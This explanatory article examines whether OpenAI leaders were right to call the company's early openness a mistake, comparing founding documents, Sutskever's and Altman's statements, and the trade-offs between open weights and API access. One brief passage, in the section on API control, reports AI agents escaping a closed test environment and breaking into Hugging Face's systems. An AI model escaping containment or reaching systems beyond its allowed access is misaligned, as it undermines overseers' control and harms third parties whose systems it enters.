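# OpenAI leaders' statements that the company's early openness was a mistake

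## What OpenAI meant by openness in 2015

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and said it would share its work with the world. In February and March 2023, Altman, the chief executive, and Sutskever, then the chief scientist, said this early thinking had been wrong because it would have meant giving away too much. In January 2025, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" for being too closed.

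People in the field use "open" to mean at least five different things, and whether the two admissions contradict each other depends on which meaning applies.

### Five things a developer can share

A developer of AI models can share its research findings, its code, the data on which it trained a model, the model's weights, or simply the use of the finished model. (Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves.) Any of these can go out without the others, and OpenAI's own releases supply an example of each:

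- In May 2020 OpenAI published its findings on GPT-3, then its largest language model, in a long paper, and kept the weights.
- In February 2019 it published code for running GPT-2, the model before that, but held back the weights of the full-sized version until November.
- In 2021 it released a dataset, GSM8K, of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked answers, without the GPT-3 models that it had trained on them.
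- In September 2022 it put the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, online for anyone to download, but not the 680,000 hours of audio behind them.
- In March 2023 it sold the use of GPT-4 and disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data.

The difference between releasing a model's weights and offering its use matters most for the later dispute. A developer usually sells use through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can watch those requests and cut a customer off, but it can do neither once the weights are public. In a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would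 never have seen them.

### What the founders put in writing

Brockman and Sutskever announced the company in a post on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as "papers, blog posts ...", that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world", and that the company would "freely collaborate with others across many institutions".

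The sentence on patents is the least qualified of these commitments, but it promises less than it seems to. Patents are public documents anyway, so OpenAI was presumably offering permission to use its inventions, and a company that never files a patent has no such permission to give. OpenAI encouraged its staff to publish but did not require it, and a researcher who published a paper but kept the code private would have met the wording. The post does not mention training data, weights or the use of a finished model.

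Researchers with close commercial ties were already often publishing their findings when OpenAI launched, as Fortune (2015) noted that day. The worry was that commercial interests guided what they worked on, and OpenAI addressed this more through its nonprofit status than through its publishing.

People remembered a broader sentence, in which OpenAI said it believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, copied the passage into its news post *OpenAI and other news* (2015) on launch day, and there the phrase reads "as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now has the version without "safely". So does an essay that the blogger Scott Alexander published six days after the launch, so if OpenAI changed the text, it may have done so within the week. The word matters less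 because there are other signs that the founders thought of openness as conditional.

OpenAI's lawyer signed the certificate of incorporation three days before the launch, and the company later attached it to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. In the certificate, the company undertakes to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Both "seek to" and "when applicable" weaken the commitment. In the form itself, OpenAI says it wants to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", which expresses a wish and doesn't mention models.

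OpenAI's firmest language on openness is in its 2016 application to the US tax authority for tax exemption. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes the application as saying that OpenAI "will regularly release its research results on its website" and reports that it will share its own software under open source licences. OpenAI described such sharing as central to its mission. In the same application, it said it meant to keep ownership of its intellectual property. The two are compatible, since an owner can license software to everybody and still own it, but ownership also leaves the owner free to license later software differently.

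OpenAI also told the public fairly early that it might keep some technologies private. An undated mission page from the years when Musk was still among its sponsors ruled out secrecy "for private benefit" but said OpenAI expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". In December 2015, OpenAI had wanted AI itself to be widely and evenly distributed. By June 2016, in a post that the Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI technical goals* (2016) reproduces, it wanted this for "AI's benefits". That was a much weaker commitment, because a company can spread the benefits of a technology while keeping the technology. Simon Willison, a software developer who compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings, found that in 2021 the goal moved further in the same direction, from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it.

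### What the founders said aloud

Altman and Musk, the co-chairs, went much further that month in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" rather than only by Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, adding that others could adapt the work without having to share their versions.

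Altman's statement included none of the certificate's qualifiers. He also conflated making software open source with making it usable by everyone. Everyone can use some software that isn't open source, such as ChatGPT, and people who lack the computers to run open-source software can't use it.

Musk has since given "open" its widest meaning. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury that he had come up with the name and that "open" stood for "open source" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). He had a great deal to gain from that reading and was speaking more than ten years after the launch. The jury later rejected his suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle what the word meant in 2015. Altman's answers to Levy give Musk's account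 some support, because Altman also used the term "open source" in the month of the launch.

It is unclear how much of this was a plan and how much was recruitment. On 22 November 2015, Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the launch post and asked what he thought of "that kind of messaging". Brockman wrote that he did not want to pull punches and would be comfortable with a stronger message if it felt right. The email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows the founders choosing how boldly to speak, which is ordinary for a launch and does not prove bad faith. In *OpenAI charter*, a forum thread on the company's later charter, an outside commenter quotes the Levy interview and says that actual OpenAI staff had never, to the commenter's knowledge, endorsed such a strategy, and had always called openness conditional.

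OpenAI promised in writing to share its findings and some software, with exceptions, but its spoken promise was to share everything. When Altman and Sutskever later called the early thinking a mistake, they were mainly taking back the spoken promise.

### The case for putting AI in many hands

OpenAI's founders favored openness because they feared concentrated power. Before the launch, they discussed over dinner whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems controlled by large corporations or with many independent ones. They settled on many, because competing systems would check one another. Greenspun (2023) quotes this account in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, apparently from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. For this reason, Musk thought outsiders should be able to build on OpenAI's source code. He had Google in mind, and testified in 2026 that he had found its co-founder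 Larry Page insufficiently worried about safety.

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its technology. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that just as most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. But if a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else" went wrong, or Dr. Evil got it, he said, nothing would be left to counteract it. In another part of the interview, quoted by the forum commenter, Altman added that secrecy has seldom kept technology secure, and that nobody has a good way to choose a single party to hold it, whether Google, the American government or the Chinese government. He acknowledged that one could never be completely certain.

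Altman granted that there would be bad actors. He claimed that distributing AI widely would lead to many failures small enough for others to repair, while concentrating it would risk one failure that nobody could repair. People who distrust every candidate for sole control have a reason to accept the smaller failures to avoid the irreparable one. Showing only that openness is dangerous does not answer this argument, which compares the risks of openness with those of concentration.

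Altman's analogy with human society assumes that defenders gain about as much from the technology as attackers do. Suppose that one user in a thousand means harm. If blocking an attack takes about as much effort as mounting one, the other 999 can do it easily, and they could still do it if blocking took fifty times as much. But suppose that some attack needs to succeed only once, and that each of a thousand attackers has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The well-meaning majority helps only to the extent that it can lower each attacker's chance, and whether it can depends on the kind of attack. Publishing a fix for a software flaw may protect millions of machines, but there is no equivalent patch for a new pathogen.

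The argument also works only if AIs do what their users want and progress is slow enough that many parties have systems of similar strength at the same time. Alexander objected within the week that neither condition was safe to assume.

The 2015 argument also assumed that publishing research would put AI into many hands, an assumption critics at the time mostly passed over. The founders then thought that progress came from the ideas of top researchers and that supercomputers mattered less, as OpenAI (2024) recalled when it explained its plans for a new corporate structure. If ideas are scarce, a paper and some code give an outsider most of what the laboratory has. But OpenAI came to believe that the most advanced AI would take ever more computing power, and estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion. A reader without that kind of money could learn from its papers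 how such a system works but could not build one. If computing power is scarce, the 2015 argument favours whatever gets capable systems to people, which might mean releasing weights or selling cheap accounts, rather than publishing in particular.

OpenAI still uses this argument. *Our principles* again describes a choice between power held by a small handful of companies and power spread among people, and says the company's goal is to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. OpenAI has also written that it trusts the good uses to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", which is the same argument as the 999 against the one. But it no longer concludes from this that the code should be open source. Hundreds of millions of people with ChatGPT accounts do have AI in their hands in one sense, but a single company controls their access to it, and the founders had set out to prevent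 a single company from having control.

### From the founding to GPT-4

Altman's statement of February 2023 falls just before the last entry below, and Sutskever's of March 2023 just after it.

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces itself as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges.
- January 2016: work begins, by Altman's account in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025).
- 2017: early results include a bot for the video game Dota and a method of training AI on human preferences.
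- April 2018: in OpenAI's *Charter* the mission becomes to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full-sized model, which it releases in November.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm with capped returns, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
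- June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product.
- September 2022: OpenAI releases the weights of Whisper.
- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI launches GPT-4 and withholds the details of how it built the model.

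## Sutskever's argument: open release is wrong once AI is powerful enough

### The interview of March 2023

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-4, The Verge published James Vincent's interview with Sutskever, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*.

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if you believe, as OpenAI does, that AI or AGI will at some point be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it. "It is a bad idea," he said, and he expected that within a few years this would be "completely obvious to everyone".

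Vincent asked about research, which would normally mean findings and perhaps code, but Sutskever's reason concerned open-sourcing AGI, which would presumably mean releasing the weights of a system that nobody had yet built. Retellings often fail to distinguish the two. The Verge's headline applied "We were wrong" to "openly sharing research", and Steve Mollman (2023) presented the quotation the same way in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, published in Fortune two days later. A reader could conclude that Sutskever thought OpenAI should never have published its papers. His answer could mean that, since Vincent had asked about research, but the only reason he gave was about AGI.

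The forecast about "a few years" appears twice in Vincent's article, once beside Sutskever's remarks on safety and again after an ellipsis at the end of the "We were wrong" answer. The Verge either cut something at the ellipsis or joined two passages there, so the article doesn't show how Sutskever got from one sentence to the next.

Sutskever gave two reasons for OpenAI's decision to withhold the details of GPT-4, competition and safety, and called both "self evident". He said GPT-4 had taken pretty much everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change because the models were becoming more potent, and at some point it would be quite easy for someone who wanted to do a great deal of harm with them to do so.

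Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was hiding its training data for fear of legal trouble, since such data often includes copyrighted text. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's number of parameters. When Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data, Sutskever did not reply. The safety argument doesn't apply well to training data, because someone who knew which books and websites OpenAI had used could do little harm with the list alone, though a rival could learn a good deal from it.

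Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in the critics' idea that open models help people develop safeguards, because more people would study the models and learn about them. He said OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems for this purpose. That access meets only part of the complaint. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the software company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail unless they know what went into it, and said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car whose training had included no snow. A researcher with access to GPT-4 could test how it handled a particular situation, but couldn't look up whether OpenAI had trained it on similar examples.

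### The fuller version at Stanford

Sutskever gave a longer explanation in a talk at Stanford University. The university's entrepreneurship site, Stanford eCorner, posted a clip of it on 26 April as *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He began with the case for openness, citing the founders' worry about concentrated power almost unchanged since 2015. He seemed about to answer this ("But this argument..."), then broke off, mentioned the obvious commercial incentives against open source, and went on to a longer-term argument against it.

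Sutskever based that argument on a hypothetical AI that, when told to set up a biological research laboratory, would do the paperwork, rent the space, hire the technicians and pull the experiments together by itself. He asked whether a developer should open-source that too. He said that open-sourcing is "a great thing" while models are at the lower end of capability, but that at some point they will be so capable that open-sourcing them will be "obviously irresponsible". He acknowledged that people could debate where that point lies.

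The interviewer asked whether this reasoning had led OpenAI to close its models, or whether it had needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever said that capability was "still not that high", too low for safety to be the main reason. He said the field was in "the competitive phase" and that safety would become the obvious and immediate reason later. He had now told two interviewers much the same thing, so the Verge remark was not a slip. There is good reason to believe him when he ranks safety second, because an executive defending an unpopular decision would normally want to present it as the main reason.

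### The argument in steps

Put together from both occasions, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI models will go on becoming more capable until they are extremely powerful.
2. Above some level of capability, anyone who wants to do great harm with a model can do it easily.
3. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can run it, and the developer can neither monitor the use nor take the model back.
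4. Above that level, the harm from misuse outweighs whatever openness achieves, including outside study of the model and a check on concentrated power.
5. Therefore, releasing the weights of a model above that level is wrong.
6. OpenAI set out to build such a model and said it would share what it built.
7. Therefore, OpenAI was wrong.

Sutskever stated steps 1, 2 and 5 more or less in these words. He left out step 3, but few people would dispute it.

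His laboratory example is meant to support step 2, but it illustrates power more than harm. He never said that the laboratory would make anything dangerous, so listeners have to assume that it would make a pathogen. Plenty of hospitals and small universities would like to have such an AI. Several of the tasks also depend on people who can refuse, such as the landlord, the technicians and whoever sells the materials. A fairly capable model may still be safe to release if those people carefully check who they are dealing with, while even a weaker one may be dangerous if they don't. Sutskever described the threshold as a matter of how capable and smart the neural networks are, but it must also depend on the surrounding world, so the same model could be safe to release at one time and dangerous at another.

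Most of the disagreement is over step 4, which Sutskever didn't argue for on either occasion. More capable AI makes misuse worse, but it also makes it worse for a few companies to have sole control, as Altman had argued in 2015. The threshold exists only if the danger from misuse overtakes the danger from concentrated control as models improve. That is more likely for biology than for software, where defenders can patch flaws. So the threshold could differ between abilities, and a developer would have to weigh all of a general-purpose model's abilities together before releasing it.

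Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons not to share more about GPT-4 but that worries about centralized power were also valid. She didn't think individual companies should make such decisions, and wanted independent third parties to do more to scrutinize the risks. Her view is compatible with Sutskever's argument, which supports keeping some models closed but gives no reason to let the company that profits from them decide which ones.

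### Why the past tense is a problem

If steps 1 to 5 are all correct, OpenAI would be wrong to keep releasing models openly once they are sufficiently capable. That is a much less startling claim than "we were wrong". The steps don't show that OpenAI had done anything wrong by March 2023, because Sutskever himself thought that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the deciding factor. OpenAI's earlier models were weaker than GPT-4, and he called the open release of weak models a great thing. By that standard, OpenAI had done well to release the weights of GPT-2 and Whisper, and might have done better to release more.

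Sutskever was not against open release the year before, either. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Alex Heath, 2026) reproduces text messages from 2022 that came out in Musk's lawsuit. In them, he complained that OpenAI was treating open source as "a side show" and was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI, a rival known for its open image generator. The threshold view allows for this, since the models of 2022 were weaker still. But the motive he gave was commercial. He wanted to use open release to hurt a competitor, and in 2023 competition was his main reason for keeping GPT-4 closed. Both positions make business sense, because a company can undercut a rival by giving away what the rival offers and stay ahead by withholding what nobody else has.

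One could defend Sutskever on the grounds that nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, and a developer who releases a model past it can't take the weights back. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being past the threshold, and releasing it would then do a thousand times as much harm as the good it would do if it were safe. The expected harm is about ten times the expected benefit, so the developer should withhold the model even though it is very probably safe. This is a sound reason for caution as models approach the threshold. It might have justified withholding GPT-4, although Sutskever had two chances to give this reason and cited competition instead. It doesn't support the claim about 2015, because OpenAI had no models then.

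### Can the argument be repaired?

The best way to repair the argument is to say that OpenAI's mistake was its promise, regardless of what it later released. A promise can be wrong when it is made, even if keeping it would do no harm for years. Altman had promised Levy that OpenAI would share everything, including work that he expected to surpass human intelligence. If releasing a system like that would be irresponsible, the founders had promised to do something irresponsible, and they could have seen that before GPT-4. This removes the timing problem and fits Sutskever's answer to Vincent, which started from a belief about how powerful AI would become that the founders had held from the beginning.

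The repair still works only if OpenAI promised openness without conditions, and there is little evidence that it did. Altman's words to Levy come closest to such a promise. The founding documents included exceptions, and in a 2016 email Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open as AI advanced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury there was no record of the company promising Musk that it would open-source everything. Savitt was defending his client and spoke only of promises to Musk, so he and Sutskever could both be right. Still, the more conditions OpenAI had placed on its openness from the start, the smaller Sutskever's mistake would have been.

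A looser version of the repair doesn't depend on a strict promise. A company that shares its work for years hires people who like working that way, and outsiders come to rely on its releases, so it may have trouble stopping when it eventually has to. On this view, OpenAI should have acted from the start like a company that would one day have secrets, and should probably have chosen a different name.

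OpenAI did face consequences for changing course. After the GPT-4 launch, people suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI", and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open AI instead, Mollman reported. Musk sued in February 2024, and the case took more than two years to reach a jury. But none of this stopped OpenAI from closing GPT-4. To argue that early openness was a mistake because it made the later change harder, Sutskever would have to show that old habits delayed or weakened the change when it mattered for safety, and in his own view that time had not yet come. He would also have to weigh this harm against what OpenAI had gained from its early openness. If OpenAI had announced in 2015 that it would keep its best work to itself, it might have had a harder time hiring, and outsiders would have had less of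 its work to check.

Another argument could support the claim that OpenAI's openness was already a mistake at the time, and it addresses what Vincent asked about. Research findings build on one another, so a paper about a weak model can help somebody build a dangerous one years later. Publishing the paper might then be a mistake even if nobody could do much harm with the model it describes. This argument would need evidence of how much OpenAI's papers sped up other developers, and of whether those developers were likely to be less careful than OpenAI. Sutskever offered none in 2023. At Stanford he praised openness when capability is low, without excepting work that might lead to high capability.

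The version about the promise is the most convincing, but it makes the admission fairly modest. On that version, OpenAI's leaders are admitting only that they should have said in 2015 that they would share their work until it became dangerous, and Altman, at least, said something more sweeping.

### What Sutskever has said and done since

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy the next month. Later public statements by him on open release are hard to find, though some may exist. The best evidence of his current view is how he runs SSI.

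SSI has been far more secretive than OpenAI ever was. It published no research in its first two years, and for a long time its website had little besides a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Nvidia announced an investment in July 2026, but only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). A month later, an investor was predicting a first model within days, but the Israeli business newspaper Globes still described the company's operations as a mystery in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

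This goes well beyond what Sutskever argued for in 2023, when he objected to releasing very capable models. SSI was withholding its findings before it had any product. He may think those findings are already dangerous, or he may just not want to hand them to competitors, and an outsider can't tell which. His view of where progress comes from gives him a reason for secrecy in either case. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as summarized by 机器之心, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which developers advanced by adding data and computing power. He said the field was now returning to research. If developers now mainly need new ideas, publishing a paper gives away more than it did when they mainly needed computers.

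On 11 May 2026, Sutskever testified for about an hour in Musk's lawsuit, but neither Reuters, in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026), nor WIRED, in *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, reported any remark from him on openness. He defended OpenAI's decision to become a for-profit company, arguing that it needed a great deal of money for computing and telling the judge, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer."

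However, his sworn testimony bears on step 4, the claim that misuse is a worse danger than concentrated power. At a deposition in October 2025, posted by a forum user as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he predicted that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power". He thought it would be very hard for anyone people would describe as a saint to get there, and compared the choice to one between politicians. Reuters reported that in court the following May, he confirmed he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did so in November 2023. So when he told The Verge in March 2023 that open-sourcing AI was unwise, he was already thinking of removing the head of the company that would keep control of it.

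Those two opinions are compatible, since a person can believe both that powerful models should stay closed and that the wrong people control them. Sutskever acted accordingly when he voted to remove Altman and later started his own company. But he expects little of whoever ends up in charge, which makes closed AI look more dangerous than he allowed for in 2023. A similar worry led Altman to the opposite conclusion in 2015, that it was better to distribute the technology widely.

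## Altman and Brockman's argument: share access and benefits, not the systems

### Altman's footnote

Altman rejected OpenAI's early thinking about openness three weeks before Sutskever did. On 24 February 2023 he published an essay on OpenAI's website, "Planning for AGI and beyond", about how the company meant to get from its current models to AGI. He wrote that planning was difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and in a footnote he gave two examples from OpenAI's own history. In one of them he wrote, "We now believe we were wrong in our original thinking about openness." OpenAI had gone from thinking it should "release everything" to thinking it should "figure out how to safely share access to and benefits of the systems".

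To "release everything" would mean publishing the findings, code, training data and weights. Sharing "access" only means letting people use a finished model. People can share in the "benefits" without using the model, as when a patient takes a drug that a laboratory found with AI's help.

Altman did favor some openness. He added that OpenAI still open-sourced some things and expected to open-source "more exciting things in the future". He thought society would benefit hugely from understanding what was happening in AI, and he admitted that there was "a lot of nuance and conflict here". In the body of the essay, he listed open-sourcing models, along with the API, as a way to get more people using AI.

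He didn't explain why the original thinking was wrong. The word "safely" may refer to misuse, but he didn't describe any. He did give a reason for his other example. Once the founders saw how much scaling would matter, they concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and they came up with a new structure.

These two reversals are hard to separate, because a company that needs billions of dollars has to sell something, and it can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had more or less said so in June 2020, in a post signed by Brockman and two colleagues that introduced its API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of open-sourcing them. The first was that the income would help pay for its research. Altman's 2023 formula therefore described what the company had already been doing for almost three years.

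Altman's account of the old thinking also goes further than the founding documents, which allowed exceptions. It is hard to reconcile with a post he signed a year later, in March 2024, with Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders. Responding to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said Musk had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". If that is right, OpenAI had less to take back in 2023 than Altman suggested. Perhaps "release everything" was a loose summary, or perhaps it described his own view, which he had given Levy, more than his colleagues'. But the founders were fighting a lawsuit when they wrote the post, and Altman had no obvious reason in 2023 to exaggerate how open they had meant to be.

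### How he differs from Sutskever

Sutskever predicted that open-sourcing AI would soon seem obviously unwise, while Altman expected to do more of it. Both could be right if the "exciting things" Altman had in mind were less capable than the systems that worried Sutskever, but Altman set no capability limit. He wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deploying AI could shift, for instance if it empowered malicious actors, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. Sutskever's warning was about releasing model weights, but Altman was writing about deployment in general, which includes products like ChatGPT. He therefore allowed that even a model kept on OpenAI's own servers might become too dangerous to offer.

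An email from the previous autumn gives some idea of what Altman may have meant to open-source. On 1 October 2022 he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability or someone else did. He thought this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for newcomers to raise money, according to exhibits from Musk's lawsuit quoted by Willison (2026).

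Altman was now proposing an open release as a way to have fewer competitors, much as Sutskever had in his texts about Stability that year. In 2015 the founders had wanted the opposite, many independent AI systems. Whatever the motive, users would have gained a free model that they controlled. But OpenAI did not release a language model of this kind until August 2025, two and a half years after the footnote's promise of exciting things.

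### Brockman has not called openness a mistake

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, does not appear to have said publicly that the company's early openness was a mistake. Altman's "we" in the essay may have included Brockman, but Altman was its only named author.

Brockman came nearest to calling OpenAI's early openness a mistake in a Tech Brew interview, *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020). The reporter paraphrased him as saying that making all of OpenAI's work public "wasn't necessarily a good thing". Brockman himself said that OpenAI had realized powerful systems are "dual-use", meaning that people can do good or harm with them, and that "there's no undo button for open source". He called the decision not to open-source GPT-2 the "canonical moment".

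He had explained that decision the year before, at a conference run by the technology outlet VentureBeat. He said that OpenAI hadn't known what people would do with GPT-2, and that it needed "a dry run" so that the field would have "a norm for how you can not share". He thought the worst outcome would be a release so catastrophic that it forced a reactionary response.

A dry run is a better reason for withholding an early model than the one Sutskever gave, because it applies even if the model isn't dangerous. A laboratory that has never withheld a model may do it badly the first time it matters. But this only justifies withholding a model occasionally, which is compatible with a general policy of openness. OpenAI could practise on one model and release the others, and it did eventually release GPT-2 in full.

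Brockman may never have needed to renounce openness, because he had described it more narrowly than Altman did. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 2016, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he recommended that the country "compete on applications, but cooperate on open, basic research". He explained that companies published their basic research but not the details of their products. DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, had published the techniques it used to teach a computer to play Atari games, but not its work applying such techniques to Google's data centers. Publishing a technique put its inventor at little disadvantage, because the inventor would usually be the first to use it anyway.

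In 2016 research results and products were separate, but GPT-3 was both. Brockman told Tech Brew that it was OpenAI's first general-purpose system to be "immediately commercially valuable". Under the rule he had given the Senate, a company could now keep such a model private without changing its views. But he had been describing what commercial laboratories did, and OpenAI had presented itself as an alternative to them.

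In March 2023, the month of Sutskever's interview, Brockman talked mainly about access. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, he declined to give TechCrunch specifics about its training data, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's copy of the interview, *Interview with OpenAI’s Greg Brockman* (2023). "Getting it out in the world is how we learn," he said. In Axios' *Checking in with Open AI*, he said the company had cut prices by 70 per cent in one year and roughly tenfold in the next because it wanted the technology to be "available as widely as possible". He did not express regret about the company's earlier openness in either interview.

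He has also spoken in favor of open models. In 2023, he told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that governments should put the most capable models under special oversight, but not at the expense of the open-source community, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wants Frontier AI regulation*. When OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, he called them "complementary" to its other products, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

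In September 2026 Brockman gave Stratechery a long interview about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He would not discuss the model's architecture. Asked whether he would have structured OpenAI differently if he were starting again from first principles, he said he saw no other way the company could have got to where it was. If he meant that broadly, his answer covers the years of openness and is close to the opposite of "we were wrong".

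### What people get from an API

An example from OpenAI's reply to Musk helps show what sharing access means. Digital Green uses OpenAI's models to advise farmers in Kenya and India, and OpenAI said this had made such advice a hundred times cheaper. If a farmer asks about a disease on her maize, Digital Green's software might pass the question to OpenAI's model through the API.

Digital Green can use OpenAI's model through an API without expensive chips or staff who can run a large model, so an API can reach people who couldn't use the weights. OpenAI can also monitor requests, cut off customers and correct the model. If the model recommends a poisonous dose of pesticide, OpenAI can fix it once for every customer, whereas if it had released the weights, each person running a copy would have to hear about the problem and decide to install a new version.

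OpenAI exercised much of this control in 2020, when it opened the API to a limited group, reviewed each application before it could go live, and asked developers who their end users were and how they would handle misuse. It considered tools especially risky if they let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject. It said it would cut off uses such as harassment, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

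But only some of these advantages require a developer to keep the weights private. OpenAI argued in 2020 that models of GPT-3's size were so costly to run that few besides larger companies could have used them, so the API would make them more accessible to small businesses. It could have released the weights and still sold the API. Other companies could then have run GPT-3 and sold access too, perhaps for less, which would have helped small businesses but reduced OpenAI's income. The reasons to withhold weights are therefore income and control over misuse, not wide access in itself. Altman's footnote oversimplifies the choice by treating access and release as alternatives, when a developer can offer both.

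The control also works only while the developer can contain its own model. OpenAI had not released the weights of the AI agents it was testing in the summer of 2026, but the agents escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brockman conceded to Stratechery that the AI had done "very creative things" to get there.

### What an API can't provide

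An API lets people outside OpenAI put questions to a model and study its answers, but not look inside it to find out how it arrived at them. OpenAI acknowledged in its comment to the NTIA that open weights help academics research "the internals of AI models" and let people run models on their own devices and modify them.

The company also decides who may do the research that an API allows. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access program and was starting with what it called a very limited number. It gave priority to work on fairness and representation. That is a reasonable way to choose among so many applicants, but a researcher who wanted to study something else, or something that might embarrass OpenAI, still needed the company's approval. A provider can also show less than it used to. "Greg Brockman", an episode of the podcast *The Knowledge Project*,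 has a segment on why ChatGPT no longer shows its reasoning.

A hospital that isn't allowed to send patients' records outside its network can't use an ordinary API for them, however cheap it is. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, Brockman himself said in TechCentral's *OpenAI drops first open models since GPT-2* that people could run open models "behind their own firewall, on their own infrastructure". The smaller gpt-oss model fits on a good laptop, and the larger one on a single Nvidia chip. In 2020, the cost of running a model made an API the better way to reach people, but that is no longer true of every useful model.

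An API also gives its users no protection against the company that runs it. OpenAI can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or withdraw it. If Digital Green disagreed with a change, it could complain or switch to a competitor, but it could not keep the old version running unless it had the weights.

Open weights don't make people fully independent either. According to Goldman, OpenAI kept the training data and methods behind its most advanced models secret when it released gpt-oss. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said OpenAI had deliberately built the open models from publicly known components. Anyone can modify gpt-oss and keep running it whatever OpenAI does, but they still depend on some company for a model as good as OpenAI's best.

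### Was publication only a means?

The best defence of Altman's formula is that OpenAI wanted people to benefit from AI and that publishing was only ever one way to achieve this. An early Brockman interview, Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, describes the aim as ensuring that AI's benefits are "distributed broadly and evenly". Sutskever was more explicit in the 2016 email that OpenAI quoted against Musk. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI" once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

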